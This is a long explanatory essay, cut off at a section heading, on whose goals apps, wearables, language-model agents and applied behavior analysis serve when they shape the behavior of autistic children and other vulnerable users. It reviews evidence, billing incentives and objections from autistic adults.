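# Whose Goals an AI Serves When It Shapes the Behavior of Vulnerable Users

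## The people involved and what it means to shape behavior

Schools, clinics, care homes and families use software that observes a person and is designed to change their behavior. Some of it uses artificial intelligence, such as a watch that infers from a child's movements whether the child is calm, or a language model that runs conversation practice for autistic children, and some is far simpler. The people it targets are often children, disabled people or others who rely on daily care, and their caregivers usually choose the system and its goals.

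I-Connect is a simple, free app from the University of Kansas. A teacher picks a yes-or-no question, which appears on a pupil's phone or tablet at intervals during the school day for the pupil to answer. The University of Kansas' *Using I-Connect as a Self Monitoring Intervention* (2022), a set of training slides, recommends "Are your hands calm?" and advises against "Are you stimming?" Stimming, which clinicians call stereotypy, means repeated movements or sounds, such as rocking, hand flapping or humming, that many autistic people use to regulate themselves. The gentler wording still targets the same behavior, because a pupil whose hands are flapping has to answer no, and the question comes back a few minutes later.

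According to the slides, teachers should choose a behavior that matters to the student and that the student is willing to change. They should also look at how classmates perform and set a similar goal. If a student sees nothing wrong with flapping their hands, a goal of still hands would meet the second instruction but not the first.

### Who wants what

The pupil in this example is the steered user, the person whose behavior a system observes and tries to change. Caregivers are parents, guardians, teachers, therapists or care workers with authority over the steered user or duties toward them. The deployer installs the system and sets its goals, and may be a caregiver or an organization such as a school. The people involved also include whoever pays for the system and whoever wrote its software.

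Borisinkoff (2026) interviewed nine parents from seven families in the American Midwest for *In Parents' Voices*. Most saw no need to treat stimming unless it threatened the child's safety or health or kept the child from taking part in things. "If it helps him stay calm, why would I take that away?" one of them asked. Their exceptions were toe walking that caused pain, self-hitting, pacing that kept a child out of class activities, and movements that made crossing a road dangerous.

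A teacher who wants less disruptive behavior may be thinking of the pupil's prospects, the other pupils and the lesson plan at the same time. Whittemore, Ross and colleagues (2019), writing for special educators, advise a plan to reduce stereotypy when it interferes with learning or leads to isolation or disruption. Disruption depends partly on other children, so humming that is harmless at home can be a problem during a spelling test. *Evaluating the Effects of Self-Monitoring of Performance with a Peer Component* links disruptive behavior to peer rejection and suspension, and adds that teachers spend a good deal of time dealing with it.

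A payer's reasons for supporting an app can have less to do with the individual child. Grants from the US Office of Special Education Programs supported I-Connect, according to the University of Kansas' *KU develops app to help students self-monitor behavior, stay on task* (2020). In Canada, researchers planned a trial of iSTIM, an app that guides parents in reducing their child's stereotypy (repetitive behavior such as rocking). The trial description in Veeva's *Using mobile technology to reduce stereotypy* justifies the app by the shortage of specialists, long public waiting lists and the high cost of private services. Those are good reasons to want a cheap treatment, but they have no bearing on whether a particular child's rocking needed treating.

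Developers want people to use their system and want evidence that it works. The University of Kansas' *Peer-Reviewed Articles* lists a 2015 study by Crutchfield and colleagues in which stereotypy fell markedly in two autistic students who used I-Connect at school. Most of the other studies on the list track on-task or disruptive behavior. An observer can count these behaviors, so they are easier to measure in a trial than how a pupil feels by the end of the day.

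These people's aims can diverge even if none of them is selfish or careless. Waddington, Minnell and colleagues (2023), in *Community perspectives on the appropriateness and importance of support goals*, surveyed 87 autistic adults, 159 parents of autistic children and 80 professionals in New Zealand and Australia about goals for a hypothetical three-year-old. All three groups put the same aims at the top: adults changing how they support the child, less harmful behavior, and a better quality of life. They disagreed about goals that target autistic traits, such as making eye contact or having fewer intense interests. Among the autistic adults, 72 percent judged at least one such goal inappropriate, compared with 35 percent of parents and 36 percent of professionals. The autistic adults are an imperfect stand-in for the children, since their average age at diagnosis was 27 and few had an intellectual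 disability, but they are the only group in the survey who had been autistic three-year-olds.

### Reinforcement, shaping and proxy measures

Reinforcement is any consequence that makes a behavior more likely to recur. If a toddler says "please", gets a biscuit, and then says "please" more often, the biscuit is reinforcement. The definition depends on the effect, whatever anyone intended, so a scolding can reinforce misbehavior if the child wanted attention, and praise that changes nothing is not reinforcement.

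*CalmReminder* (Arakawa, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reminds parents to encourage children aged 6 to 12 with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) when they are calm. Parents notice a child running around the room more readily than one sitting quietly, so the quiet spells go unpraised. The child wears a smartwatch, and when its motion data suggest a calm moment, the parent's phone shows a reminder to say something supportive. Some mothers in the four-week trial took up the practice, but one stopped because her child found the compliments awkward.

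A language model can deliver reinforcement directly. *From Synthesis to Clinical Assistance* (2026) sets out written instructions for an AI agent designed for autism intervention. The agent should begin with praise when the child gives a relevant answer, offer help when the child is silent, and acknowledge an irrelevant answer without praise before giving the instruction again. If the child repeats a response, the agent should neither accept nor reinforce it. Someone decided that the agent should praise relevance and not repetition, and that decision applies in every conversation the agent has. Repeating phrases is also one of the habits that the parents in Borisinkoff's work described. One mother found that interrupting her child's routine of repeated lines distressed the child, who then started again from the beginning.

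Shaping uses reinforcement to build a behavior in small steps, rewarding each closer approach to a target. A swimming teacher praises a child first for putting her face in the water, later only for floating, and finally only for a proper stroke. I-Connect's slides follow the same pattern. If a pupil usually stays focused for five minutes, the first question should come after four and a half minutes, so that the pupil starts with a success. If the pupil is far behind classmates, the teacher sets the goal at or just below the pupil's current level and raises it week by week. This is considerate teaching, but because each new goal looks much like the last, a pupil can come much closer to behaving like the rest of the class without anyone asking whether the pupil wanted to.

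To reward a behavior, a system first has to detect it. Usually it detects a proxy measure instead, which is something easy to record that stands in for what one cares about. For example, parents treat an empty plate as a sign of a well-fed child, but the child may have given the food to the dog.

CalmReminder infers calm through two proxies, the child's movement and the mother's judgment. The watch records acceleration, and a simple statistical model fitted to each family predicts from this how the mother would rate her child's activity on a scale from 1 (very calm) to 5 (very active). A predicted rating below 3 triggers the reminder. The personalized models accounted for 44 percent of the variation in held-out ratings. During the trial, mothers judged the child calm at 78 percent of the calm-triggered reminders they answered, against 38.7 percent when reminders came at random times. This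 doesn't establish that the children were calm, because a boy sitting miserably on the stairs moves about as little as a boy absorbed in a comic.

Rewarding a proxy makes the problem worse, because people learn to produce whatever earns the reward. One of I-Connect's sample questions for engagement is "Are your eyes on the lesson?", and a pupil can look at the board while thinking about something else. Measuring the real aim as well as the proxy partly guards against this. In a 2019 study on the University of Kansas list, Beckman and colleagues combined I-Connect with goal setting and rewards for two autistic pupils. Time on task rose from 46 to 96 percent for one pupil and from 14 to 91 percent for the other. The researchers also scored the pupils' schoolwork. Accuracy on math problems rose from 22.7 to 68.6 percent for one pupil, and writing marks rose from 21.4 to 61.6 percent for the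 other. Two pupils are too few to generalize far, but the scores are a reason to think these two were doing more than appearing attentive.

### Autonomy and wellbeing

Autonomy means acting on one's own aims, and wellbeing is how well one's life goes. Respecting people's autonomy usually supports their wellbeing, since they tend to know what suits them and dislike being overruled. *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a child who resisted a smart toothbrush that told her to brush up, down, left and right. Her family put the same instructions into a children's song, which respected her dislike of being ordered about and still aimed at clean teeth.

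Another mother in the study had a harder problem. Her son insisted on going out alone, and when he caught her behind him he would shout, "Mom, don't follow me!" Respecting his wishes meant staying home, but he had little sense of traffic and tended to wander toward car parks, so she had reason to follow him. She settled on a location watch, which let her keep her distance and still know roughly where he was, though it left him little privacy.

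With adults, the conflict is often about everyday matters such as what to eat. For *Eating Well When Living With an Intellectual Disability*, Özdemir, Chapman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 carers in three British community homes. The health stakes are serious. The paper cites a median age at death of 66 for men and 67 for women with intellectual disabilities, more than a decade below the figures for the general population. So carers nudge residents toward lower-calorie food, while knowing that some residents have the capacity to choose for themselves. One carer described suggesting a healthier swap to a resident who sometimes put both items in the basket, "because she thinks that is what you want her to do", and so neither made her own choice nor improved her diet.

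Some behavior analysts have long defended people's right to make bad choices. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* uses a phrase from Bannerman and colleagues about the freedom to "eat too many donuts and take a nap". Few would extend that freedom to walking into traffic. Most of the behaviors that caregivers ask software to change fall between these two in risk, and legal standards for deciding on another person's behalf are attempts to define where in that range someone else may decide.

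### Dependence, and three questions to ask of any system

A vulnerable user is someone who, through age, disability, illness or dependence, is less able to refuse, leave or complain. Vulnerability depends as much on the person's situation as on any diagnosis. The University of Kansas' *What is I-Connect?* describes an app that people can choose to use on their own. An autistic office worker who installs it to stay on task can delete it at any time. For pupils, a "mentor", typically a teacher, creates the account in a separate portal, and a nine-year-old using the same software has to keep answering its prompts or visibly refuse.

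Consumers normally protect themselves from a bad product by no longer using it, complaining about it or buying another. These protections are weaker when one person chooses the product and another has to live with it. A child cannot walk out of school or move house. In the CalmReminder trial, the mothers gave consent. Four families dropped out, and in three of them the mother withdrew by emailing the research team, which a seven-year-old wearing the watch is unlikely to do.

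Complaints can also fail when a program treats them as misbehavior. One boy in Xiang and colleagues' study turned his back on the household camera, covered it or demanded that his mother switch it off. He could not fully explain why, but she understood him. A behavior program might instead record such an act as a problem to correct, because researchers commonly count noncompliance as disruptive behavior, alongside aggression and self-injury. The protest then becomes evidence that the child needs more of the program. When it comes to switching products, the buyer provides both the money and the feedback. When the University of Kansas reported that I-Connect had been well received, it cited special education teachers and school district special education administrators.

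If the usual safeguards are weak, it matters more how the people in charge set up the system. One can learn most of what one needs to know by asking who chose the goal, who measures success, and who can stop the system.

The hardware rarely determines whose goals a system serves. Two research groups used much the same device, a smartwatch, for quite different purposes in systems for autistic people. *WearSense* (Amiri, Peltier and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that detects stereotypic movements. *Emotional Self-Regulation of Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Torrado, Gomez and Montoro, 2017) describes one that detects signs of an outburst and shows the wearer ways to calm down, but even there, caregivers or relatives wrote the calming strategies. Xiang and colleagues, citing a critical review of autism technology by Spiel and colleagues, ask "whose goals define support?"

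On the second question, adults do most of the measuring. In CalmReminder, mothers rated the calm moments and the children gave no ratings. I-Connect does better because it records the pupil's own answers, but the teacher reviews the charts, and a pupil may well tap the answer the teacher hopes to see.

The power to stop is the easiest of the three to check. Ending a recording on the CalmReminder watch requires a four-digit PIN, which the designers added to prevent accidental taps and to keep control with parents. The mother of the boy who covered the camera agreed to switch it off for a while. For I-Connect, the University of Kansas advises pupil and mentor to discuss phasing out the questions once the pupil regularly meets the goal, so a pupil who never wanted calm hands would have to meet that goal before the discussion.

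## Behavior therapy for autistic children: how it works and who judges its success

Applied behavior analysis (ABA) is a family of therapies that use praise, prompts and step-by-step targets to change behavior by arranging what comes before and after it. Therapists began using these methods with young autistic children in the 1960s, decades before they appeared in apps. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn in *The Comprehensive Autism Care Demonstration* (2025) against thinking of ABA as a single treatment. Their committee counted 21 separate techniques as ABA, from scripted instruction to coaching for parents.

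### What happens in a session

The best-known format is the discrete trial, a short exchange with four parts. Suppose a therapist wants a four-year-old boy to learn the word "cup". She puts a cup and a shoe on the table and gives the instruction "Touch the cup." She then gives a prompt, which is any help he needs, such as pointing at the cup or guiding his hand. He touches the cup, which is the response, and she rewards him with praise and ten seconds with a toy train. If he touches the shoe, he gets no train, and she tries again with more help. She notes the result, clears the table and starts over. An hour can contain dozens of these trials.

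A boy who touches the cup only when somebody points at it has learned to follow the pointing finger. The therapist therefore fades the prompt, withdrawing it bit by bit. She guides his whole hand at first, then only taps his elbow, then glances at the cup, and finally gives no prompt. She can also fade the prompt by delaying it, helping at once in the first trials, then after two seconds, then after five, so that he has time to answer on his own.

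Children often try to get out of these lessons. If the boy sweeps the cup off the table and the lesson stops, he is likely to sweep it off again tomorrow, because escaping the task has reinforced the sweeping. Behavior analysts use the word extinction for withholding the consequence that keeps a behavior going. In escape extinction, the therapist does not let refusal end the task. She puts the cup back, repeats the instruction and, in some versions, moves his hand through the action. He may sweep harder for a while before he gives up, because sweeping used to work.

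This makes sense if the boy is bored and the skill is worth having, but much less sense if he has an earache. Escape extinction works by making refusal useless, whatever the reason for it, and a child who cannot speak has few other ways to stop a session.

Functional communication training deals with part of this problem. The therapist first works out what the behavior gets the child, then teaches an easier way to get the same thing, such as handing over a card that means "break". She gives the break when the child uses the card and stops responding to the sweeping. The method still includes extinction, but the child has another way to get a break.

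Naturalistic methods begin with something the child already wants. A girl reaches for a bottle of bubbles. The adult holds it, waits, and blows bubbles when the girl makes a sound close to "bubble". The bubbles are both the subject of the lesson and the reward, unlike a toy train given as a reward in a lesson about cups. If the girl wanders off to the sandpit, the adult usually follows and finds something to teach there. Researchers call these programs naturalistic developmental behavioral interventions, and the Early Start Denver Model is a well-known example. The adult still chooses speech as the goal and controls the bubbles, but the girl has much more say over what happens next than a child doing set exercises at a table.

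### Lovaas and the forty-hour week

In a 1987 study, Ole Ivar Lovaas, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, used discrete trials in an intensive treatment for young autistic children. Nineteen children under four received more than 40 hours a week of one-to-one treatment for two years or longer. Lovaas compared them with 19 children who received ten hours a week or less and 21 others whom his team did not treat. Nine of the 19 children in the intensive group went on to pass first grade in an ordinary class and score in the normal range on intelligence tests, compared with only one of the 40 children in the other two groups.

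Those results gave many parents hope at a time when doctors offered little, but the study had serious weaknesses. Lovaas assigned children to groups based on therapist availability rather than at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Passing first grade in an ordinary class also depends partly on how willing the school is to keep a child there.

Therapists in the program punished aggression and self-stimulation (now usually called stimming) by shouting "no" or slapping the child on the thigh after ignoring the behavior, using time-outs and teaching alternatives had failed to stop it. The study's design makes it impossible to tell how much the slaps contributed to the results. Mainstream programs have since given up slapping but kept the long weekly hours. Rodgers, Simmonds and colleagues (2021), in *Intensive behavioural interventions based on applied behaviour analysis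 for young children*, trace early intensive behavioral intervention to the 1987 paper and put its usual dose at 15 to 50 hours a week.

Lovaas's standard of success also survived in some places. He counted a child as a success if the child's test scores and schooling were like those of other children. Under that standard, a miserable child could count as a success, while a child who was much better off than before might not.

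### Why families want it

Many families come to ABA with problems far more urgent than eye contact. A child may bang his head until it bleeds, run into traffic, still be in diapers at eight, or be unable to tell anyone that his stomach hurts. Parents can want these things to change without wanting a less autistic child. The child would probably want most of them to change too, and some cannot wait until he is old enough to discuss them.

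In ABA, a therapist can teach a child to use the toilet by breaking the task into steps, prompting each one and rewarding progress. She can have the child practice stopping at the curb on a quiet street until the child does it reliably. If a child bangs his head, she can look for what the banging achieves. If it reliably ends a noisy lesson, she can teach him to ask for a break with a card, which gives him the same relief without the injury. The National Academies found two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) of functional communication training. These reported that communication improved and challenging behavior decreased.

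Much of the evidence for such specific techniques comes from single-case experiments. The researcher counts the head-banging every day for a while, introduces the treatment, withdraws it and then brings it back. If the count falls, rises and falls again in step with the treatment, the changes are unlikely to be a coincidence. For skills that a child won't unlearn when treatment stops, such as using a toilet, researchers start the treatment at different times with different children and check whether each child improves only after starting.

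The repeated switching matters because children change anyway. Penner, Zwaigenbaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth* that challenging behavior in autistic children tends to decline somewhat over the years. A parent who compares a child's behavior now with a year ago will often see progress whatever the therapist did. Single-case experiments largely avoid mistaking this change for an effect of therapy, but they involve few children, and a fall in head-banging over six weeks is weak evidence of how the child will be doing in five years.

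Military families told the National Academies' committee about repeated assessments, compulsory parent training and trouble finding therapists, but many stayed in the program because they valued the progress their children made. Parents on public insurance value the therapy too. *Families fear cuts as autism therapy scrutinised* (Hassanein, 2025) reported that many feared losing it to state cost-cutting. Fifteen hours of therapy a week also give parents time when they are not coping alone. That relief is a good reason for public support, but it benefits the parent and would be just as large if the child learned nothing.

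### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies committee had to settle a dispute over insurance coverage for ABA. TRICARE, the US health program for military families, had covered ABA only through a temporary scheme that enrolled roughly 16,000 people. The Defense Health Agency, which runs TRICARE, held that the evidence did not meet its standard for proven medical care. The committee disagreed, finding "strong evidence of efficacy and effectiveness", and advised the agency to end the temporary scheme and cover ABA as a basic benefit.

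The committee commissioned a review for that conclusion, covering six earlier meta-analyses of comprehensive programs, which work on many skills at once for at least ten hours a week over six months or more. After removing duplicates, the reviewers had 37 controlled trials, four of them randomized. The main gains were in IQ and in adaptive behavior, meaning everyday skills such as dressing and communicating. IQ rose by roughly 7.5 to 12 points more than in the comparison groups, depending on the meta-analysis. Gains in language were smaller, and changes in social skills and autistic characteristics were too small to be clinically significant.

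Rodgers and colleagues had found something similar when they reanalyzed the original records of 491 children from ten studies. After two years, children in intensive ABA-based programs had gained 14 more IQ points and 7 more points on a standard scale of adaptive behavior than children who received ordinary services or a mixture of methods. Both differences are large enough to matter to a family, but all ten studies were at risk of bias, often because they had not randomized the children or because the assessors knew which children had received the therapy. Groups involved in delivering the therapy had run most of the studies. Few studies had followed children for longer than two years or measured the outcomes that autistic people describe as most important.

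The committee also found that the agency allowed therapists to treat only the core symptoms of autism, such as repetitive behavior, and prohibited them from targeting activities of daily living, such as using the toilet. The agency, which paid for the therapy, had therefore ruled out some of the goals that families and autistic adults would find easiest to agree on. The committee recommended lifting the restriction.

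### What happens without the caregivers' ratings

Sandbank, Bottema-Beutel and colleagues (2023) reviewed a much wider range of treatments in *Autism intervention meta-analysis of early childhood studies (Project AIM)*, published in the medical journal *BMJ*. They pooled 252 studies of 13,304 autistic children under eight, covering every non-drug approach tested against a comparison group. They then applied increasingly strict standards to see which effects remained.

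The first analysis included only randomized trials. Behavioral interventions, a category that included discrete trials and early intensive programs, improved social-emotional or challenging behavior with an effect size (Hedges' g) of 0.58, meaning that treated and untreated children differed by 0.58 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated child did better than about 72 percent of the untreated children. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.11 to 1.06, so the true effect could be so small that a family might not notice it or large enough to be obvious.

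Next, Sandbank and colleagues removed every outcome that relied on a report from a caregiver or teacher. No significant effect of behavioral interventions remained, but this doesn't show that the therapy had no effect when someone neutral measured it. There were too few direct measurements to produce an estimate. Sandbank and colleagues gave a pooled estimate only where they had enough data to make it reliable, and Penner and colleagues' table of the results shows a dash for behavioral interventions at this stage.

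That leaves two ways to interpret the 0.58. The first is that caregivers see real changes that tests miss. Tantrums happen at bedtime and in supermarkets. A mother may see them drop from five a day to two, while an examiner who spends an hour with the child in a quiet room may see none. Sandbank and colleagues also found that effects across all treatments were larger in settings that resembled the therapy, so a child could improve at home without showing it with a stranger.

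The second possibility is that the ratings reflect what caregivers hope. Parents in these trials usually know whether their child is getting the treatment. They may have rearranged their working lives for it, and they like the therapist. Researchers call the resulting error placebo-by-proxy bias, because the parent has a placebo response to the child's treatment. The risk is greatest when parents deliver the therapy themselves, because they are then rating their own work. A parent may also have become calmer and find the same tantrum less alarming, which is good for the household but isn't a change in the child's behavior.

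Both are probably partly true, and existing trials cannot show in what proportion. Parents do not always report improvement. The Defense Health Agency, relying mainly on parents' questionnaires, told Congress that many children in its program showed no change or got worse. The National Academies rejected this use of the scores because the agency had no proper plan for evaluating the therapy with them. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how the same children would have fared untreated. Researchers could feasibly run a better test by recording ordinary evenings at home and having people who don't know which children had the therapy count the outbursts.

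Even that test would leave out the child's opinion. A boy may have fewer outbursts because he can now ask for a break, or because he has learned that protest achieves nothing. His mother and a neutral observer would record the same improvement in both cases. The behavior analyst Montrose Wolf addressed part of this problem in 1978 with the concept of social validity, the idea that a treatment's goals, methods and results should matter to the people they affect. But researchers who ask only the parents about social validity learn what the parents value, not what the child values.

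The strictest standard in the meta-analysis allowed only outcomes from assessors who did not know which treatment a child had received. Only one effect remained significant under that standard, an improvement of 0.30 from naturalistic programs on measures of autistic characteristics. Sandbank and colleagues were uneasy about this result because the scales also pick up neutral or useful traits, such as an intense interest in one subject, so a better score can simply mean the child seems less autistic. But they thought better social communication probably explained most of the change.

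The researchers put treatments delivered mainly by computers, tablets or robots in a separate category, which had grown from 10 to 30 studies in four years. In randomized trials, these treatments had an effect size of 0.33 for improving social communication and 0.57 for improving social-emotional or challenging behavior. The second figure was almost the same as the one for behavioral therapy. When the researchers excluded caregiver and teacher reports, the estimate for social-emotional or challenging behavior was 0.64, but it was less certain, with an interval from just below zero to 1.36. The exclusion removed only one of the eight studies, so this comparison is weak evidence about how much parents exaggerate.

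Most of the better evidence on technology concerned narrow skills that the program itself had taught. A child who learns to match faces to the word "angry" on a tablet will do well on a test of matching faces to words. The trials provide much less evidence about whether he notices that his sister is angry.

### Why the two verdicts differ

The National Academies committee and Sandbank's team drew on overlapping research but reached very different conclusions because they were answering different questions. The committee had to decide whether ABA met a federal rule that calls for well-controlled studies of meaningful outcomes, though not necessarily randomized ones, and also gives weight to the positions of professional bodies. Sandbank and colleagues assessed how much confidence each effect deserved, and treated randomization as the minimum standard.

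That choice removes most of the evidence for comprehensive programs, because only four of the committee's 37 trials were randomized. The excluded studies have some value, but families who obtain 30 hours of therapy a week may differ from those who don't in income, persistence or distance from a clinic. Sandbank and colleagues also noted that most of the newer randomized trials of behavioral therapy tested focused techniques such as functional communication training. They found only one new randomized trial of early intensive behavioral intervention.

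The two groups also defined ABA differently. The National Academies count naturalistic programs as ABA because they use prompting and reinforcement. Sandbank and colleagues put them in a separate category, which had the best results, with an effect of 0.36 on social communication that did not depend on caregivers' reports. If those trials were counted as ABA, the *BMJ* paper's findings would be considerably more favorable to ABA, but they would still offer little support for the adult-led table work that many clinics provide.

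The committee emphasized two outcomes, IQ and adaptive behavior. An examiner tests IQ directly, so a parent's hopes have less influence on the score. Researchers usually measure adaptive behavior by interviewing a caregiver, whose hopes could influence the answers, as they could with the ratings of tantrums.

Both groups had ties to the field. The committee included specialists in behavior analysis and people with experience as autistic adults or parents. Sandbank had been paid by law firms representing Australia's disability insurance scheme, which pays for such therapies, and one of her co-authors part-owned a practice that sells behavior-analytic services.

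"Strong evidence" is a generous description of a literature with so few randomized trials of full programs. The committee's advice on coverage is easier to defend. The committee found that the Defense Health Agency was holding ABA to a higher standard than speech or occupational therapy, which TRICARE already covered. An insurer can reasonably pay for a treatment that helps many children while researchers still argue about how much it helps. Penner and colleagues call the yes-or-no label "evidence based" outdated. Parents need to know which technique works for which goal, and they can't learn that from the label.

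### How many hours

Increasing the amount of therapy takes up more of a child's time, unlike increasing the dose of a pill. Forty hours a week is as long as an adult's working week, and it leaves less time for play, friends, school and doing nothing in particular.

In 2024 Sandbank and colleagues published a further analysis of 144 studies with 9,038 children, whose average age was about four. As Penner and colleagues summarize it, the researchers measured the amount of treatment per day, its overall duration and its total hours. None of these was associated with how much children benefited within any type of treatment. The analysis did not support a minimum number of hours either.

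This does not prove that extra hours are useless. Studies differ in many respects besides hours. Children with greater needs may receive more therapy and progress more slowly, which would hide a benefit. Brief programs also tend to teach narrow skills, and researchers find larger effects when they test exactly what a program taught. The National Academies point to strong published criticism of the paper's methods and to other studies in which more hours were associated with better results. Penner and colleagues also cite a recent meta-analysis in which intensity and duration did influence outcomes. But in the one new randomized trial of early intensive behavioral intervention, which compared it with the Early Start Denver Model at different intensities, neither the type of program nor the number of hours made a significant difference.

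The committee judged that 10 to 20 hours a week may help many autistic children, that those with the highest support needs may require 30 to 40, and that no single figure suits everyone. It also reported that, between 2018 and 2023, 60 percent of the children from military families who received ABA had less than five hours a week, and only 4 percent had 20 or more. Researchers have hardly studied general programs of under ten hours a week. So the trials behind the committee's main finding tested many more hours of therapy than most of these children got, although a few hours may be plenty for a single goal such as toilet training.

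Because the case for very long weeks of therapy is so uncertain, anyone who proposes one should have to justify it. A clinician who wants 35 hours a week for a four-year-old, for example, should be able to explain what the last 15 hours are meant to achieve.

### What researchers did not look for

A family deciding on treatment needs to know about harm as well as benefit, but there is little research on harm. Drug trials routinely record adverse events, meaning anything bad that happens during or after a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. Bottema-Beutel and colleagues reviewed 150 reports of treatment studies with young autistic children and found that only 11 mentioned adverse events, even to say there had been none.

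The larger review in 2023 found only a slight improvement. About 10 percent of its 289 reports mentioned adverse events. Among those that did not explain how the researchers had looked for such events, 76 percent reported none, compared with 50 percent of those that described at least some monitoring. This suggests that researchers who look for problems are more likely to find them. The adverse events reported included intense aggression in a child and serious damage to a parent's mental health.

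None of the reports mentioned a plan to check for lasting harm after treatment ended. Some autistic adults say that behavior therapy left them with trauma, and these trials can't show whether they are right. Sandbank and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet weigh the benefits of any of these treatments against the harms. This applies to naturalistic and technology-based programs as much as to discrete trials. If a robot bored or frightened a child, these studies would be as unlikely to record it as if a therapist had done so.

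### Who gains from more therapy, and who from less

Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP) have become major buyers of ABA. The *State Medicaid & Children's Health Insurance Program Applied Behavior Analysis Toolkit* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees both programs, gives the totals. The two programs spent $1.94 billion on ABA in 2021 and $10.1 billion in 2025, an increase of 421 percent. About 15 percent of the 2025 total went to treating conditions other than autism.

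When CMS (2026) announced the toolkit, it contrasted the 421 percent increase with growth of only 67 percent in the number of autistic children receiving services. This comparison makes the increase look more suspicious than it is, because the 67 percent covers autistic people who used any Medicaid or CHIP service. According to the toolkit, the number of autistic children receiving ABA rose by 189 percent. That explains a large part of the increase, but the rest is still considerable. *Autism Therapy Spending Quintuples, Prompting Federal Push For State Oversight* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that median spending per child rose from $8,903 in 2021 to $21,203 in 2025.

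Autism therapy has grown partly for good reasons. Doctors diagnose more children, all 50 states have laws or guidance requiring certain private health plans to cover applied behavior analysis (ABA), and families who once went without now get help. But clinics also generally earn more when they bill more hours. Private equity firms bought at least 500 autism clinics in a decade, according to *North Carolina projects $1B autism therapy spending* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), which summarizes an investigation by *The New York Times*. The same investigation found that a quarter of children treated at autism clinics spend nearly eight hours a day in therapy, according to *Autism therapy boom strains Medicaid budgets*, also from Becker's Behavioral Health.

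*The Wall Street Journal* compared the 2024 Medicaid bills of five chains backed by private equity with those of local competitors. The chains together billed 29 percent more hours per patient each week, according to EconoTimes's *Medicaid and CHIP Paid $10.1 Billion for ABA Services in 2025* (2026). One chain's average in Arizona was 94 percent higher than that of its local rivals, while another chain billed fewer hours than its competitors. Former employees described pressure to keep schedules long. The companies denied this and said that children's needs determine the hours, and the four with higher averages argued that their patients differ. They could be right, since billing records don't show how much help a child needs, but 94 percent is a large gap to attribute to differences between patients.

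The Council of Autism Service Providers (CASP) is the clinics' trade association, and its members are paid for providing treatment. CASP's *Evidence About ABA Treatment* emphasizes the "critical role of treatment intensity", but CASP has said that its guidelines do not call for 40 hours a week for every child.

Those who argue for fewer hours have money at stake as well. Witchey (2026), in *Autism Care Should be Measured by Outcomes, Not Hours*, cites the 144-study analysis and asks clinics to justify intensive schedules by each child's progress. Witchey heads the Association for Behavioral Health and Wellness, whose member companies insure mental health care and save money when children receive less of it. CMS is also a payer, but its concern about waste has some basis, since audits in seven states found at least $198.4 million in improper payments for autism services. Many of the problems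 were missing or inadequate records, which may or may not mean that a child got poor care.

Witchey's most useful point is that the same organization may assess a child, recommend the number of hours of therapy and then collect payment for them. The National Academies would have a professional behavior analyst set the hours, based on the child's goals, other services and rate of learning, with input from the family and the child. That expertise is necessary, but the analyst often works for the clinic. An insurer's reviewer has an incentive to approve fewer hours and has usually never met the child. An independent assessor who is paid the same regardless of the number of hours would be better placed to decide than either of them.

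LaDeana Thompkins told the *Journal* that her family had tried to cut her son's schedule of roughly 40 hours a week at Action Behavior Centers so that he could go to kindergarten. EconoTimes reports that the company challenged parts of this account and said it supports families who choose school, even when its clinicians recommend otherwise. In nonbinding guidance, CMS now advises states to check whether intensive schedules leave the time a child needs for school, rest and family life.

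## The objection from autistic people and the replies

Some autistic adults object to ABA no matter how few hours it takes. Many of them support the neurodiversity movement, which treats autism and similar conditions as human variation that others should accommodate rather than defects to remove. They complain that ABA's goals are wrong because they aim at looking normal, that its method is wrong because it rewards obedience, and that it causes lasting harm. One can accept any of these complaints and reject the others. For instance, a clinic that stops slapping improves its method but may keep the same goals.

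### Looking normal

Lovaas wrote in 1987 of making autistic children indistinguishable from their normal friends. *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis* (Mathur, Renz and Tarbox, 2024) collects responses to that ambition from autistic writers. Amy Sequenzia, who does not speak, calls ABA "autism conversion therapy". The comparison has some historical basis, since Lovaas also co-wrote a 1974 paper on treating "deviant sex-role behaviors" in a boy. Behavior analysts now condemn conversion therapy, but these writers believe autism programs still treat a difference as a fault.

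Their usual example is stimming, which autistic adults in research by Kapp and colleagues described as a calming rhythm that helped them cope with noise, racing thoughts or strong emotion. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* describes a double standard in which therapists work to reduce an autistic person's hand flapping but see nothing wrong with other people's foot tapping.

In *Ethical Concerns with Applied Behavior Analysis for Autism Spectrum "Disorder"*, Wilkenfeld and McCarthy turn this complaint into an argument in medical ethics. They grant, for the sake of argument, that autism is a disability and that ABA changes behavior as intended. They imagine a boy who shakes his arms, follows the result of every professional wrestling match, and has stopped going to school because the noise overwhelms him. If a therapist gets him to stop talking about wrestling, either he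 no longer cares about it, or he still cares and has learned to keep quiet.

If the boy no longer cares about wrestling, the therapist has closed off one way he might have developed. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy compare this to giving a gay teenager a pill that makes him straight. If the boy still loves it, he has to act against his inclinations, like a gay man trained to marry a woman. They think this outcome is more likely, because researchers judge ABA almost entirely by what children do and rarely ask what they feel.

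A four-year-old cannot decide on his own treatment, and Wilkenfeld and McCarthy accept that his parents may decide for him. But they argue that his parents must still respect his interests when they decide. Even a toddler has an interest in acting on his own wishes and in turning his likes into lasting pursuits. His parents may override these interests only for a good reason.

An obvious objection is that parents change their children all the time. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy reply that laziness, for example, is arguably a moral failing and autism is not. This isn't convincing, because parents also teach swimming and table manners, and a child who can't swim has done nothing wrong. Their better reply is that few people would put a lazy child through 25 to 40 hours of therapy a week.

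The argument works well for the wrestling and less well for skills that a child lacks. A girl who learns to hand over a card that means "break" has neither lost an interest nor hidden one. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy agree that attending school and using language are reasonable goals, but they object to ABA as the means, partly because a therapist who trains a child to use the toilet may never find out what frightened him about it. That is a reason to look for a fear first, but it doesn't make the training wrong for a child who isn't afraid.

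### Learning to obey

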